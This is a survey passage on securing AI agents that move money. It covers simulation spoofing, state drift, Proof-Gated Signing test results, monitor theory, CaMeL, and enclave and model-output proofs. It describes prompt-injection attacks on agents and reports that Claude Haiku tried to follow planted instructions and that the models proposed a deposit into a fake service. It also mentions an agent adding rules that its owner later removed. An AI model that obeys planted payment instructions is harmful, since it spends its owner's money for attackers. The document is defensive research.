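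A reviewer can also miss harm if it sees only part of what is happening. *Your Agent Says Yes* (2026) tested a model that could allow, flag or block agents' trades in a simulated market. The model received one agent's proposed actions, a limited memory and up to five of that agent's earlier messages. Each part of a scheme spread over several agents could therefore look harmless, and blocking one agent's trade did not restrain another agent's next trade.

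### When the blockchain changes after the check

All three checks can be correct and still fail to protect the wallet, because the blockchain can change between the time a transaction is checked and the time it executes. This change is called state drift. Other people's transactions cause it all the time, and an attacker can cause it deliberately.

Scam Sniffer's *Transaction Simulation Spoofing* describes a user who lost 143.45 ether, about $460,895, on a website that offered a free payout. The wallet's simulation showed the user receiving a tiny amount of ether. The attackers then changed the data stored in the contract, the user signed about 30 seconds later, and the transaction emptied the wallet. CryptoSlate's *Crypto phishing scams drained $10.25 million in January* reports that this technique caused $471,000 in losses in January 2025. The similar amounts suggest that this theft happened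 that month and made up nearly all of those losses.

A fresh simulation just before signing would have caught that theft, because the change came before the signature. Blockaid's *Dissecting TOCTOU Attacks* (2024) describes a theft on the Solana blockchain that such a simulation would not have caught. The attackers waited until they had the signed transaction, switched their program to its malicious behaviour, and submitted the transaction. It executed within seconds, seven blocks after the switch, and took about $3,000.

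Ordinary activity on a blockchain often changes what a transaction will do. *EVM Workloads in the Wild* (2026) re-ran transactions from September 2025 on slightly earlier states of Ethereum and of Base, a faster network built on top of it. The most recent state it used was from the end of the previous block. Even then, when the original run and the re-run changed the same stored item, they wrote the same value only 78.5% of the time on Ethereum and 67.8% on Base, averaged over transactions. With a state about a minute old, Ethereum's figure fell to 65.3%.

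These figures exaggerate the danger to a payer. The stored item that differs may be a supplier's balance, which another customer's payment can change in the meantime without affecting the firm's own payment. Automated trading also made up 43.6% of Base's transactions in 2025. Droll (2025), in *Permuting Transactions in Ethereum Blocks*, found much less variation after shuffling the transactions within more than 335,000 Ethereum blocks. Only 6% of transactions used a different amount of gas, the unit of computation that determines the fee. That measure probably understates the variation, because a swap can use the same gas and get a worse price. Neither study measured how much money anyone lost.

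### Putting conditions on the result

A post-condition is a condition on the result of a transaction. If it fails, the whole transaction is undone, so no accurate prediction is needed. Exchanges have long offered a simple version in which the trader sets a minimum output for a swap, such as 3.94 ether. When an agent does the trading, however, the agent chooses the minimum, and a manipulated agent can set it to zero. The minimum also protects only one asset in one swap.

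A wallet can itself add conditions that stop a transaction if its result differs materially from the preview. Berger's *Phantom enhances anti-spoofing transaction security using Lighthouse Protocol* describes how Phantom, a Solana wallet, does this with checks from Lighthouse, an open-source program. Blockaid points out that the extra instructions can push a transaction over Solana's size limit, and that most wallet-draining attempts on Solana don't depend on the result differing from the preview.

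*EIP-7906* (Forshtat, Nacson and colleagues, 2025) proposes building post-conditions into Ethereum. A final, read-only step could examine every change a transaction had made to balances or stored data, and cancel the transaction's main actions if they broke a condition. The proposal is still a draft, and its security section lists several limits. A spender can still use an old allowance, because the spender's own transaction doesn't carry the condition. A transfer to another blockchain may finish there later, where the condition doesn't run. Forshtat and colleagues also warn against comparing the result with a price that the transaction itself could have moved; a number fixed at signing is a safer reference.

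### Deriving the conditions from a policy

Somebody still has to choose the right conditions for each transaction. *Proof-Gated Signing*, a preprint by the independent researcher Bravish Ghosh, automates the choice. A program called the guard holds the signing key, and the agent can only propose transactions to it. The guard and the wallet then proceed as follows:

1. **Simulate.** The guard runs the proposed transaction on a copy of the current state and then discards the copy.
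2. **Extract the effects.** It reads off how the wallet's balances, allowances and ownership of contracts changed. It refuses the transaction if money went to an unlisted account, an untrusted contract kept an allowance, a contract that the wallet owns changed hands, or a token without a known price moved.
3. **Test the policy over a range of prices.** A solver, which is a program that searches for values satisfying a set of mathematical conditions and can prove that none exist, looks for prices at which the simulated result would break the policy.
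4. **Derive the post-conditions.** The wallet may send no more than in the simulation and must receive at least 99% of what it received there. The solver checks that every result within these bounds satisfies the policy. If some don't, the guard demands the full simulated amount and tries once more before refusing.
5. **Sign and enforce.** The wallet's `executeChecked` function records the balances, runs the transaction and compares the result with the post-conditions. If any fails, it undoes everything.

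The policy limits unexplained losses. Let Δₐ be the change in the wallet's balance of asset a, pₐ its price, and πₐ the amount paid to approved payees. The unexplained loss L and the value V that leaves the wallet, apart from approved payments, are

L(Δ, p) = −Σ Δₐpₐ − Σ πₐpₐ

V(Δ, p) = Σ (max(−Δₐ, 0) − πₐ)pₐ.

A payment of 1,000 USDC to an approved supplier gives L = 0, because the payment explains the whole fall in the balance. For other transactions, the policy requires

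L ≤ sV + f and W_spent + L ≤ W_max,

where W_spent is the loss so far in the session. In the tests, Ghosh set s to 3%, f to $25 and W_max to $5,000 per session, and let each price vary by 0.5% either way.

Ghosh concedes that this policy doesn't need a solver, because ordinary code could test the extreme prices and reach the same answer. A solver is more useful for rules that link several assets. When it rejects a transaction, it also gives the agent a concrete example of what would go wrong.

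### One swap from start to finish

Suppose the agent proposes to sell 10,000 USDC when ether costs $2,500, and the simulation returns 3.98 ether. At these prices the swap costs $50. The worst prices in the range are $1.005 for USDC and $2,487.50 for ether, which give

L = 10,000 × 1.005 − 3.98 × 2,487.50 = $149.75.

The limit is 0.03 × $10,050 + $25 = $326.50, so the simulated result passes. The guard then reduces the required ether by 1%, to 3.9402, and tests the policy again. The worst loss is now $248.75, which also passes if the session has that much budget left. The post-conditions require the wallet to lose at most 10,000 USDC, gain at least 3.9402 ether, and lose none of its other tracked assets.

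In a sandwich attack, an attacker buys ether from the same exchange before the swap executes to push up the price, planning to sell it back afterwards at a profit. If the agent's swap would now return only 3.80 ether, the wallet undoes it, and the owner loses only the network fee. If it would return 3.95, the swap goes through. The attacker can therefore make the wallet receive at most 0.0398 ether, about $100, less than the simulated amount.

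The guard is stricter when the simulated price is already poor. A simulated result of 3.91 ether just passes, with a worst loss of $323.88, but it fails with a 1% tolerance. The guard therefore requires the full 3.91 ether, and an ordinary price movement could undo the swap. At 3.90 ether, the guard rejects the swap, although it costs only 2.5% at current prices.

### What the theorem guarantees

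Let cₐ be the lowest permitted change in the balance of asset a. The soundness theorem assumes that the solver has proved, for all prices p in the range and all results Δ ≥ c,

L(Δ, p) ≤ sV(c, p) + f and W_spent + L(Δ, p) ≤ W_max,

and that `executeChecked` finishes without undoing the transaction. It follows that the actual result satisfies the value policy at every price in the range. Each approved payee has also received at least the credited amount, each checked allowance is within its cap, and the wallet still owns its contracts. All of this holds whatever else happened on the blockchain after the simulation.

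The wallet measures its balances before and after the agent's actions within one transaction, and no other transaction can run in between. Any transaction that finishes must therefore have met the bounds, and the solver has already covered every result within them.

The theorem depends on five assumptions:

- The guard's code is correct, and the agent has no other way to obtain a signature.
- The wallet contract carries out `executeChecked` as specified.
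- The tracked tokens report their balances truthfully.
- The true price of each tracked asset lies within the stated range.
- The policy expresses what the owner wants.

Even if all five hold, the theorem doesn't cover assets that the guard doesn't track, or allowances that an owner grants by signing a message. The guard checks some things only in the simulation, such as whether a contract forwards the wallet's ether to an unlisted account, so drift could still defeat those checks.

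### Results on 260 scripted scenarios

Ghosh tested the system on a private blockchain with honest exchange pools, malicious contracts and a wallet holding about $1.85 million. The 260 scenarios were ten variants each of 14 kinds of attack and 12 kinds of honest task. A scenario counted as harmful if, without any defence, more than $1 went to the attacker or was destroyed, or the wallet lost ownership of its treasury contract. This definition doesn't refer to the guard's policy, so the guard could not score well just by enforcing its own rules.

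| Defence | Harmful scenarios prevented | Honest scenarios passed | Value taken or destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 140 | 120 of 120 | $12.18 million |
| Allowlist | 100 (71.4%) | 100 (83.3%) | $558,000 |
| Simulation and policy, without post-conditions | 81 (57.9%) | 117 (97.5%) | $855,000 |
| Proof-Gated Signing | 131 (93.6%) | 117 (97.5%) | $42,000 |

The allowlist did better than simulation partly because most of the attacks used unlisted contracts. It also blocked all ten legitimate swaps on an unlisted exchange.

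Fifty of the harmful scenarios involved drift. Simulation without post-conditions missed all 50, and the allowlist missed 40. With post-conditions, no attacker gained anything. The wallet undid 40 of the transactions. In the other ten, an attacker read the post-conditions before the transaction executed and looked for a profitable sandwich attack that stayed within them. The attacker had to pay the exchange's 0.3% fee on both trades, which left no profit, so the agent's swaps went ahead normally. With other trade sizes or a looser tolerance, such an attacker might have made money.

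One drift attack shows why the wallet has to check the payee's balance as well as its own. The attacker controlled a token with a transfer fee, set the fee to zero during the check and then raised it to between 30% and 90%. The wallet sent the right amount, but the payee received only 10–70% of it. When Ghosh removed the check on the amount received, all ten of these attacks succeeded. An independent audit found a related flaw in the first draft of the system, which credited the full intended payment even if less arrived. No solver would have detected this error, because it was in the numbers the guard supplied to the solver.

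### The nine failures and the honest refusals

All nine failures came from the slow drain, in which the agent made 20 to 30 swaps on an exchange that paid slightly too little. Each swap lost about 1.8%, within the 3% limit. The $5,000 session budget eventually stopped the drain, but it resets with each session. The attacker took $4,530 to $4,760 in each failure, compared with $5,700 to $10,800 without a defence. In the tenth variant, the guard refused the first swap.

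The guard refused three honest transactions, all swaps of roughly $100,000 to $117,000. They cost 2.2–2.6%, but could have exceeded the 3% limit at the worst prices in the range. Allowing for that range lowers the effective limit to about 2% for a $100,000 swap.

Longer use produced more refusals. In five sessions of 40 honest transactions each, 183 of 200 passed. The budget blocked nine because it counts ordinary trading costs as losses, and it ran out in three sessions after 23 to 31 transactions. Four other refusals were expensive swaps, and the last four were impossible requests to withdraw more than the wallet had deposited. When the simulated exchange prices drifted from the guard's reference prices, only 155 passed. An honest transfer to another blockchain would also fail unless the owner had specifically allowed it, because money leaves the wallet and nothing comes back in the same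 transaction.

The checks added a median of about 41,000 gas, or 46%, to these fairly small transactions. With ether at $2,500, that costs about $0.10 when the network is quiet and $3.08 when the gas price is 30 times higher. The cost would matter for x402's 29-cent payments, but hardly for a $10,000 swap. The guard took a median of 0.16 seconds to decide.

### What the second model caught and missed

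Ghosh also had Claude Opus 5.5 review 120 of the scenarios, half of them harmful. Claude prevented 58.3% of the attacks, while Proof-Gated Signing prevented 93.3% of the same attacks. Showing Claude the simulation changed which attacks it stopped, but not how many.

With the simulation, the reviewer caught all five variants of a fake exchange, up from one without it, because the simulation showed that the money would not come back. But the reviewer also approved all five variants of an attack in which the exchange's owner replaced its code after the check, up from two without the simulation. The simulation showed no problem because it ran before the replacement. Five variants are too few to measure this effect well, but it makes sense that a reassuring preview would mislead a reviewer.

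The reviewer also caught risks that the guard doesn't check for. Without the simulation, it refused all five large swaps that were open to a sandwich attack, because the agent had set their minimum output to zero. It refused five harmless swaps for the same reason, which was cautious but reasonable. But it approved every deposit into a fake service for moving ether to another blockchain, because the request looked just like a real one. The guard refused those deposits because the wallet got nothing in return.

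In 20 further episodes, Claude Opus and the smaller Claude Haiku each operated the wallet in ten tasks, six of which contained planted instructions. Both ignored a false invoice and a fake exchange, but both proposed the deposit into the fake service, which the guard refused. Haiku reported that it had also tried to follow two other planted instructions, but a safety filter in the software running it blocked those attempts before they reached the guard. The live episodes therefore tested the guard against only one successful deception. The models also knew they were on a research test system, which may have made them more careful.

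### How strong is the evidence?

Ghosh designed both the defence and the test suite, and the percentages depend heavily on which attacks the suite includes. The ten variants of each attack almost always ended the same way, so the results are closer to 14 observations than to 140, and the published 95% confidence interval of 88–97% overstates their precision. If the suite had contained a second slow-drain attack with the same results, the prevention rate would have fallen from 93.6% to 88%. A complete rerun gave identical outcomes, which shows only that the software is deterministic.

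The theorem is better evidence than the percentages because it doesn't depend on the choice of attacks, and its proof is short enough for an outsider to check. It is less certain that the code matches the theorem, as the audit showed. Ghosh suggests testing the guard against attacks written by people who have never seen it, which would be much more convincing. Replaying real thefts would help too.

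Tests of other guards in 2026 measured different things, so their results are hard to compare. *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (2026) describes agents that traded real money within limits on trade size, permitted tokens and minimum output. They could make swaps on one exchange but could not withdraw the funds. In a separate internal test, newer models raised the share of correctly constructed swaps from 87% to 96%, and further checks raised it to 99.9%. These results are encouraging for preventing honest mistakes, but they don't show how well the checks would work against an attacker.

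In *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026) also require a proof before an agent may act. A system called the Airlock checks the proof and controls access to the operation. They prove that the agreed constraints hold throughout execution, even if the agent is hostile. They separately set out the conditions under which meeting those constraints makes the real-world outcome safe.

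In *AllPath* (Zhang, 2026), an agent traded with pretend money and proposed changes to its own strategies. Each change had to pass a series of checks in code. The agent's owner rejected two proposals that had passed every check because he disagreed with the agent about the market. When the agent was later allowed to adopt some changes without approval, he removed 11 of the 19 rules it had added, typically after about eight days.

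## Which rules can be enforced by machine at all?

Some rules are beyond any enforcement layer, even one with perfect code. Some of these limits are logical, and computer scientists worked them out long before AI agents handled money. Others arise because some facts can't be observed by any program and some situations weren't foreseen by anyone.

### What a monitor can achieve by refusing

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) studies monitors that watch a program step by step and stop it when the next step would break a rule. A wallet that refuses payments works in much the same way, except that the agent can try something else after a refusal. Schneider points out that this option doesn't enlarge the set of enforceable rules.

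Such a monitor can observe only the steps taken so far, which restricts the rules it can enforce in three ways. Whether a run of the program breaks a rule must depend on that run alone, because the monitor cannot compare it with other runs that might have happened. A rule cannot allow a violation on the condition that a later step repairs it, since the program might stop before then. Every violation must also be detectable after a finite number of steps, or there would be no point at which the monitor could refuse.

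Rules that meet these conditions are safety properties, which require that some bad thing never happens. A run that breaks a safety property does so after a finite number of steps, and nothing that happens later can undo the violation. "Never pay more than $1,000 at once" is a safety property, because a single payment of $1,200 breaks it permanently. Schneider proved that this kind of monitor can enforce only safety properties.

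A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. Formally, every finite run has at least one continuation that satisfies the property. "Eventually pay every valid invoice" is an example. However long an invoice has waited, the agent could still pay it tomorrow, so the agent has never definitely broken the rule. Even if a violation could be detected, refusing payments would not get the invoice paid.

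Many ordinary instructions combine a prohibition with a requirement. "Pay every valid invoice exactly once" forbids paying an invoice twice, and a wallet can block the second payment if it records invoice numbers. The instruction also requires that each invoice be paid in the first place, which the wallet cannot ensure by blocking payments.

| Rule for the bookkeeping agent | Kind of rule | Can the wallet enforce it by refusing payments? |
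|---|---|---|
| Never pay more than $1,000 at once | Safety | Yes |
| Never spend more than $4,000 in a week | Safety | Yes, with a running total |
| Eventually pay every valid invoice | Liveness | No |
| Pay every valid invoice within 30 days | Safety | No, because the wallet cannot stop the clock |
| Pay only for work the supplier has done | Safety | Only if somebody reports the work truthfully |
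| Never let planted text influence a payment | Neither, because it compares possible runs | Only by enforcing a stricter rule |

The 30-day rule shows that some safety properties are unenforceable too. An unpaid invoice definitely breaks the rule on day 31, and the wallet cannot prevent this because it cannot stop time. Schneider makes the same point about a rule limiting how many seconds anyone may wait for a shared resource.

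The rule about planted text can't be enforced either, but for a different reason. Whether the text influenced a payment depends on what the agent would have paid without it, which the monitor never observes. Schneider notes that monitors said to control the flow of information actually enforce a stricter rule. For example, a wallet could refuse every payment whose details came from an email. That would stop planted text in emails from changing those details, but it would also block legitimate invoices.

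Refusing a payment can never break a spending cap or an allowlist, so a wallet that refuses everything satisfies every limit of this kind. For the same reason, the firm can add a second monitor without weakening the first if every payment must pass both. Adding a policy to a system like AESP can weaken the existing limits, because the system approves a payment if any one of its policies allows it.

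### Holding back, adding and undoing

Monitors can do more than refuse actions. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003), in *Edit Automata*, analysed monitors that can suppress a program's actions, insert actions of their own, or do both, and called the last kind edit automata. In their view, a good monitor makes every run obey the rule and preserves the meaning of runs that already obey it. Suppressing and inserting actions adds nothing to the rules a monitor can enforce if the program can attempt any sequence of actions and the monitor must pass on each acceptable one immediately. These powers become useful when the monitor may delay actions.

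Suppose the firm requires every payment to have a matching entry in its accounts. If the wallet releases the payment first, the agent may crash before making the entry. If the wallet refuses the payment, it may block an agent that was about to make the entry. An edit automaton can hold the payment until the agent submits the entry and then release both. Ligatti and colleagues give the example of a market where customers can take apples and pay for them in either order, but neither action takes effect without the other.

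For runs that eventually end, Ligatti and colleagues prove that an edit automaton can enforce any rule that a program can check on a single run. This monitor holds everything back until the sequence so far is acceptable, and then releases it. If the agent never pays a certain invoice, the monitor can satisfy the rule "pay every invoice that arrives" by suppressing the invoice's arrival. A real wallet can't do that, and the supplier would still be owed the money, so the result is less useful than it sounds.

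A bookkeeping agent also has no set end date. In a later paper on programs that may run forever, *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005) show that edit automata can enforce rules under which a good run keeps returning to an acceptable state. Edit automata cannot enforce the rule that a program must eventually close everything it opens if the program can have two things open at once.

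Invoices can follow the same pattern. Suppose each new invoice arrives before the agent pays the previous one. The agent pays every invoice, but at least one is always outstanding. A monitor that released nothing while any invoice was outstanding would never release anything. It could instead pay the invoices itself, but it would then have to decide which were valid, duplicating the agent's bookkeeping.

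Blockchains can suppress a transaction's effects with the revert operation, which *Deductive Verification of Smart Contracts with Dafny* (2022) describes as restoring a contract's state from before the transaction. A contract can let a series of steps run, check the result, and keep or discard all of them. *Monitoring the Future of Smart Contracts* (Capretto, Ceresa and Sánchez, 2024) gives the example of a loan that the borrower must repay within the same transaction. A monitor normally can't enforce repayment by refusing actions, because repayment is a promise about the future. In this case, if the borrower hasn't repaid by the end of the transaction, the whole transaction is reverted, including the loan.

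*Transaction Monitoring of Smart Contracts* (2022) shows that blockchains of the time gave a contract no general way to check a transaction after the contract had run its own last step. The post-conditions in Proof-Gated Signing avoid this limitation for a wallet's own transactions, because the wallet runs all the other steps inside one of its functions.

A transaction normally can't be undone once it commits. Capretto and colleagues propose allowing more time on optimistic rollups, which are networks that process transactions separately from the main blockchain and wait about a week for challenges before the results become permanent. A contract could mark a transaction as undecided and let later transactions confirm or cancel it within a fixed window. The bookkeeping firm's payment could then be confirmed only if a delivery report arrived in time.

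The drawback is that later transactions may depend on undecided ones. With a window of k transactions, the system might have to track up to 2ᵏ⁺¹ − 1 possible states, or 2,047 for a window of ten. Suppliers might also dislike shipping paper before they know whether they will keep the money.

No technical system can undo effects outside its control. Ligatti and colleagues observe that a monitor cannot simulate sending an email, wait for the reply, and then cancel the email. Sebastian Heyneman's agent did this kind of damage at Davos when it made a promise in a message.

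### Facts that a contract cannot check

"Pay only for work the supplier has done" is logically no harder to enforce than a spending cap, because the violation, a payment without the work, happens at a definite moment. But a contract on a blockchain can test only the data on that blockchain and in the transaction it receives, so it has no information about boxes of paper unless somebody supplies it.

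A developer therefore has to substitute a rule that the contract can check, such as "pay only if the holder of key D has signed a delivery report for this order". The contract can enforce this rule perfectly, but the firm gets what it wanted only if the reports are true. Blockchain developers call a service that supplies outside facts an oracle. Gong lists the integrity of oracles among the trust problems that remain when smart contracts automate finance.

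Each possible holder of key D has a weakness. The supplier knows what it sent but profits from a false report. The courier is more neutral but knows only that a box arrived. The firm's storekeeper can open the box, but a firm short of cash may tell the storekeeper to delay signing. If two of the three had to sign, a single lie would not be enough, but the courier and the storekeeper might both copy the supplier's delivery note. For a repaired roof or a consultant's report, people may honestly disagree about whether the work is done.

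Even a simple term such as "payment" must be defined carefully. Schneider gives the example of a rule against sending messages after reading a file, which works only if the monitor recognises every way of sending a message. Similarly, Anthropic's shopkeeping agents gave value away through discounts and store credits, which a rule about payments would not cover.

### Misusing authority the agent really has

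In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Norm Hardy describes an accident on a shared commercial computer. A compiler, a program that translates other programs into runnable form, had permission to write in a system directory so it could record usage statistics. The directory also held the customers' billing file. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and when one user named the billing file, the compiler overwrote it.

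The operating system had checked that the compiler was allowed to write there, but not whose request the compiler was carrying out. A program in this position is a confused deputy, because it uses authority from one party to serve another.

The bookkeeping agent is in the same position. It has the owner's authority to pay, but it takes amounts and account numbers from invoices that other people wrote. If planted text describes a fake overdue balance of $900 with an approved supplier, the wallet allows the payment because it is within the agent's limits and the wallet has no record of what prompted it.

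CaMeL, a system that Google DeepMind published in 2025, keeps such a record. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain how it divides the work between two language models. If the owner asks the agent to pay this week's bill from the paper supplier, the first model sees only that request and writes a short program:

```
invoice = read_email("paper supplier")
bill    = quarantined_model("find the amount and account", invoice)
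pay(bill.account, bill.amount)
```

The second model reads the invoice and fills in the amount and the account, but cannot use tools. Ordinary code runs the program and labels each value with its sources and the people who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy checks these labels and allows or refuses the action.

A sentence planted in an invoice cannot add a second payment, because the model that writes the program never reads the invoice. The sentence could still change the account number or the amount. A policy can protect the account number by requiring it to come from the firm's own supplier list.

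The amount is harder to protect because it normally comes from the invoice. One of Nikolaou and colleagues' sample rules forbids a transfer if either the recipient or the amount comes from an untrusted source. Under that rule, the agent could not pay the amount on any emailed invoice. The firm would have to take the amount from its own order, or accept the supplier's figure up to some cap. The sample rule is an example of the stricter rule Schneider described, and it blocks some honest payments.

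### How well CaMeL works, and what it costs

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a public set of prompt-injection tests, while completing a comparable number of tasks. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, October 2026) reports results for teams of agents, using an extended version of AgentDojo and five language models. Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% of the time when each agent used it. None succeeded against a version the researchers designed for teams.

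The researchers ran these tests without any of CaMeL's security policies, because the results would otherwise have depended on which policies they chose. The figures therefore show how well CaMeL protects the agents' plans, but they are much weaker evidence that it would protect the amount on an invoice.

The 0.2% also makes the ordinary version look safer for teams than it is. Peters-Gill and colleagues built an attack that succeeded even though every agent in the team used CaMeL. An agent can handle text as untrusted data but then include it in its instructions to another agent, which trusts it. The new version sends instructions and data separately. CaMeL's guarantee for single agents does not automatically extend to a team, whereas Schneider's monitors can be stacked. The bookkeeping firm would have to consider this if its agent hired another one to chase late deliveries.

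The amount of work lost to CaMeL seems to depend heavily on the model. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that their team version reduced the number of tasks completed, but only modestly for the strongest models. Nikolaou and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo using the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 and no attacks. The agent completed 49 of 97 tasks, including only 6 of 16 in banking.

CaMeL's policies blocked at least 17 of the 48 unfinished tasks, including six in banking. In another 22, the rules allowed the plan but the plan didn't do what the user wanted, probably more because of the small model than because of CaMeL. The comparison didn't include the same model without CaMeL, so it doesn't show how many of the 48 tasks the model would have finished on its own.

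Schneider's theorem covers only monitors that observe steps as they happen, so its limit also doesn't apply to checking a whole plan in advance. CaMeLoT, a system by Nikolaou and colleagues, maps every path CaMeL's program could take. It then checks rules such as "every path that accepts an invoice later pays it", and prompts the model to repair a plan that fails.

In a test with plans for handling security alerts, CaMeLoT caught all seven deliberately faulty plans, while a simplified CaMeL caught one. The gap is unsurprising because the researchers had chosen rules that CaMeL cannot easily express. For the bookkeeping firm, such a check could show that the plan includes a payment for each invoice, but not that the account would have enough money on the day of payment.

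### Cases that nobody wrote down

Somebody still has to write the rules that a machine enforces. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares the objectives people give AI systems to contracts. Economists call a contract incomplete if it doesn't specify the right action for every situation. Nearly all contracts are incomplete, because the parties don't foresee some events, find others too expensive to describe, and couldn't prove to a court that others had happened.

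Contracts between people work even though they are incomplete, because customs, common sense and courts fill the gaps. A worker hired to carry boxes across a room will walk around a vase even though the contract doesn't mention vases, but a machine that follows only its written objective may knock the vase over.

The bookkeeping firm's policy has gaps of this kind. If a pipe bursts on a Saturday, the policy stops the agent from paying a plumber, because the plumber isn't one of the twelve approved suppliers. If an approved supplier goes bankrupt, the policy still lets the agent pay it in advance for paper it will never deliver.

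The policy does technically cover both cases, since it refuses to pay the plumber and allows the payment to the bankrupt supplier. A finite rule can give an answer in every possible situation, but nobody can guarantee in advance that all the answers will be right, so someone has to judge the cases where they are wrong. Wrong refusals are much easier to find than wrong payments, because the plumber will complain about not being paid, while the bankrupt supplier won't object to receiving money.

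One response, similar to Gong's bounded autonomy, is to narrow the task until the rules suffice. The firm could let the agent pay only if the invoice number is new, the amount matches an open order and the storekeeper has signed for the goods. If the agent misreads the amount, it won't match the order and the payment will fail. This would work well for a firm with hundreds of routine orders.

However, the firm would still depend on the judgement of whoever placed the order and whoever signed for the goods. The owner would also have to deal with price rises, partial deliveries and the plumber. CaMeL blocked six of 16 banking tasks, which suggests that the rules can leave a lot of work to people, though a benchmark is not a sample of real bookkeeping. The rules would be enough if the task were only to pay a fixed rent to one landlord, but a standing order at a bank could do that too.

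Another response is to let a model judge the user's intent within hard limits. *Harness Engineering for Financial Intelligence*, by the payment software developer fluxapay, proposes this for requests such as booking the best flight to Tokyo for under $2,000. The infrastructure enforces the budget, and simple rules reject obvious errors. The system then checks whether each payment fits the purpose of the request, and a model judges the unclear cases. This would allow a $400 airline charge but not a $400 software subscription.

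The budget is a safety property, so it holds even if the model judges badly, but the model's judgement has no such guarantee. For example, a $400 ticket for the wrong date still looks like travel. Every payment must come with a justification, but an agent that has followed a planted instruction may repeat the attacker's story there. fluxapay gives no test results, but in the Proof-Gated Signing tests, the model that reviewed transactions missed about two fifths of the attacks.

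The example also shows how a system can fill gaps without the user noticing. The user mentioned a flight and a price, but fluxapay's version of the permission covers "travel spending" and expires within a week. The user never chose either term. The agent might now be allowed to book a hotel room, but not a cheaper fare that appears after eight days.

Schneider's work suggests letting a model refuse payments but not approve exceptions to hard limits such as the weekly cap. A model that can only refuse may leave the electricity bill unpaid by mistake, but it cannot weaken the cap, because extra refusals never increase what the agent spends. If the model can also approve exceptions, the cap is only as reliable as the model's judgement.

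The firm could allow exceptions by giving the model a separate budget, such as $200 a week for payees who aren't on the list. However bad the model's judgement was, the most the firm could lose in ten days would rise only from $12,000 to $12,600. But if the plumber charged $450, the owner would still have to decide whether to pay.

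## Can cryptography prove that a decision was made properly?

Spending limits apply no matter how the agent chose a payment. Some designs also try to produce evidence about the choice itself, such as which program was running or which model wrote the payment request. One method is attestation, in which sealed hardware signs a statement about the program it is running. The other is a mathematical proof that a particular model produced a particular output.

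### Releasing a key only to the right program

Many server processors can run a program inside an enclave, a sealed area that even the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read or alter. If the bookkeeping firm wanted an enclave to guard its wallet's signing key, the set-up would go roughly like this:

1. The chip's manufacturer gives each chip a secret attestation key and certifies the matching public key.
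2. The firm loads a small guard program, which contains its payment policy, into the enclave. The hardware computes a hash of the program.
3. The guard creates its own pair of keys. The hardware signs a statement containing the program's hash, the guard's public key and a random number from whoever requested the statement, so nobody can reuse an old one.
4. A key service checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the program the firm approved. If they match, the service encrypts the wallet's signing key so that only the guard can read it.
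5. The guard signs payments that satisfy the policy and refuses all others.

An ordinary policy server refuses payments too, but its customers have to take the operator's word for which program it runs.

Laz1m0v describes PRECOP, a Bitcoin wallet for AI agents, in *TEE-Hardened Autonomous Agent Wallet with Simplicity Pre-Execution*. The agent drafts a transaction, and an enclave on Amazon's servers signs it only if a policy program returns "true". The Bitcoin network doesn't check the policy, so a thief who extracted the signing key could ignore it. If the enclave fails, a group of human administrators can take control after about 24 hours. In April 2026, Laz1m0v reported results only from a test network.

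A firm could also run the whole agent in an enclave, including the AI model if the graphics processor supports this. But if the agent calls a model on another company's servers, attesting the agent's software doesn't show which model answered.

### What the hardware attacks showed

Attestation depends on the attestation key staying secret. Anyone who extracts that key can sign a false statement that the approved guard is running, and the key service may then release the wallet's signing key. The enclave also has to keep its memory private, and somebody has to check that the approved hash belongs to a program without serious bugs.

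In October 2025, researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that uses a device placed between a server's processor and its memory. According to The Hacker News (2025), the equipment cost under $1,000 and recovered secret keys from Intel and AMD enclaves, sometimes including attestation keys from fully updated machines. The stolen keys also undermined Nvidia's protection for AI workloads. SC Media reports that neither Intel nor AMD planned to issue a fix.

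*TEE Anchor* (2026) traces TEE.fail and a similar attack, Battering RAM, to a shared weakness in how the processors encrypt memory. The same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext, so an observer can recognise repeated values without decrypting them. Fixing this would require new hardware.

Both attacks need physical access, so they are harder to carry out in a guarded data centre. The risk is greater when the machine's owner has a motive to cheat. In A402, the proposal for paying and delivering together, the seller runs the hardware that is supposed to stop the seller from cheating. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes a way to assure users that a sealed program is running in a data centre. This would help against a dishonest seller, but the buyer would then have to trust the data centre's staff.

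Attackers don't always need physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) demonstrates a software-only attack on one generation of AMD server processors, EPYC Milan, that extracts the secret from which the chip derives its attestation keys. Enclaves are still useful because most thieves can't carry out these attacks, but an enclave alone is a poor defence for an account worth far more than an attack would cost.

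### Proving what a model computed

A cryptographic proof of a model's output doesn't depend on a chip keeping a secret. Let W be the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), x the prompt, r a seed for any random choices and y the reply. The proof establishes that

y = F(W, x, r)

for weights W that match a fingerprint the provider published earlier. F is the exact calculation that turns these inputs into a reply. The process has five steps:

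1. The provider publishes the fingerprint of the weights.
2. The firm sends a prompt, and the provider runs the model and returns the reply.
3. The provider's proving program records the intermediate numbers in the calculation and commits to them, so that nobody can change them later.
4. Random challenges test whether these numbers fit together. The program usually derives the challenges by hashing its own commitments, so the firm doesn't have to take part.
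5. The firm checks the answers against the fingerprint, the prompt and the reply, without running the model.

Matrix multiplication, which makes up most of a language model's work, shows why random tests are enough. Suppose the provider claims that multiplying tables A and B gives D. The firm can pick a random column of numbers v and check whether

A(Bv) = Dv.

This check takes far less work than multiplying A by B. If the arithmetic uses a finite field of q numbers, an incorrect D passes with probability at most 1/q. Real systems use more elaborate tests built on the same idea. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) puts the error of one such system at 2⁻¹⁰³, which is negligible.

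A zero-knowledge proof reveals nothing beyond the truth of the statement it proves, so a company can use one to prove which model it used without disclosing the weights. Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 19,000 of them would reveal the weights. That does no harm if the weights are already public.

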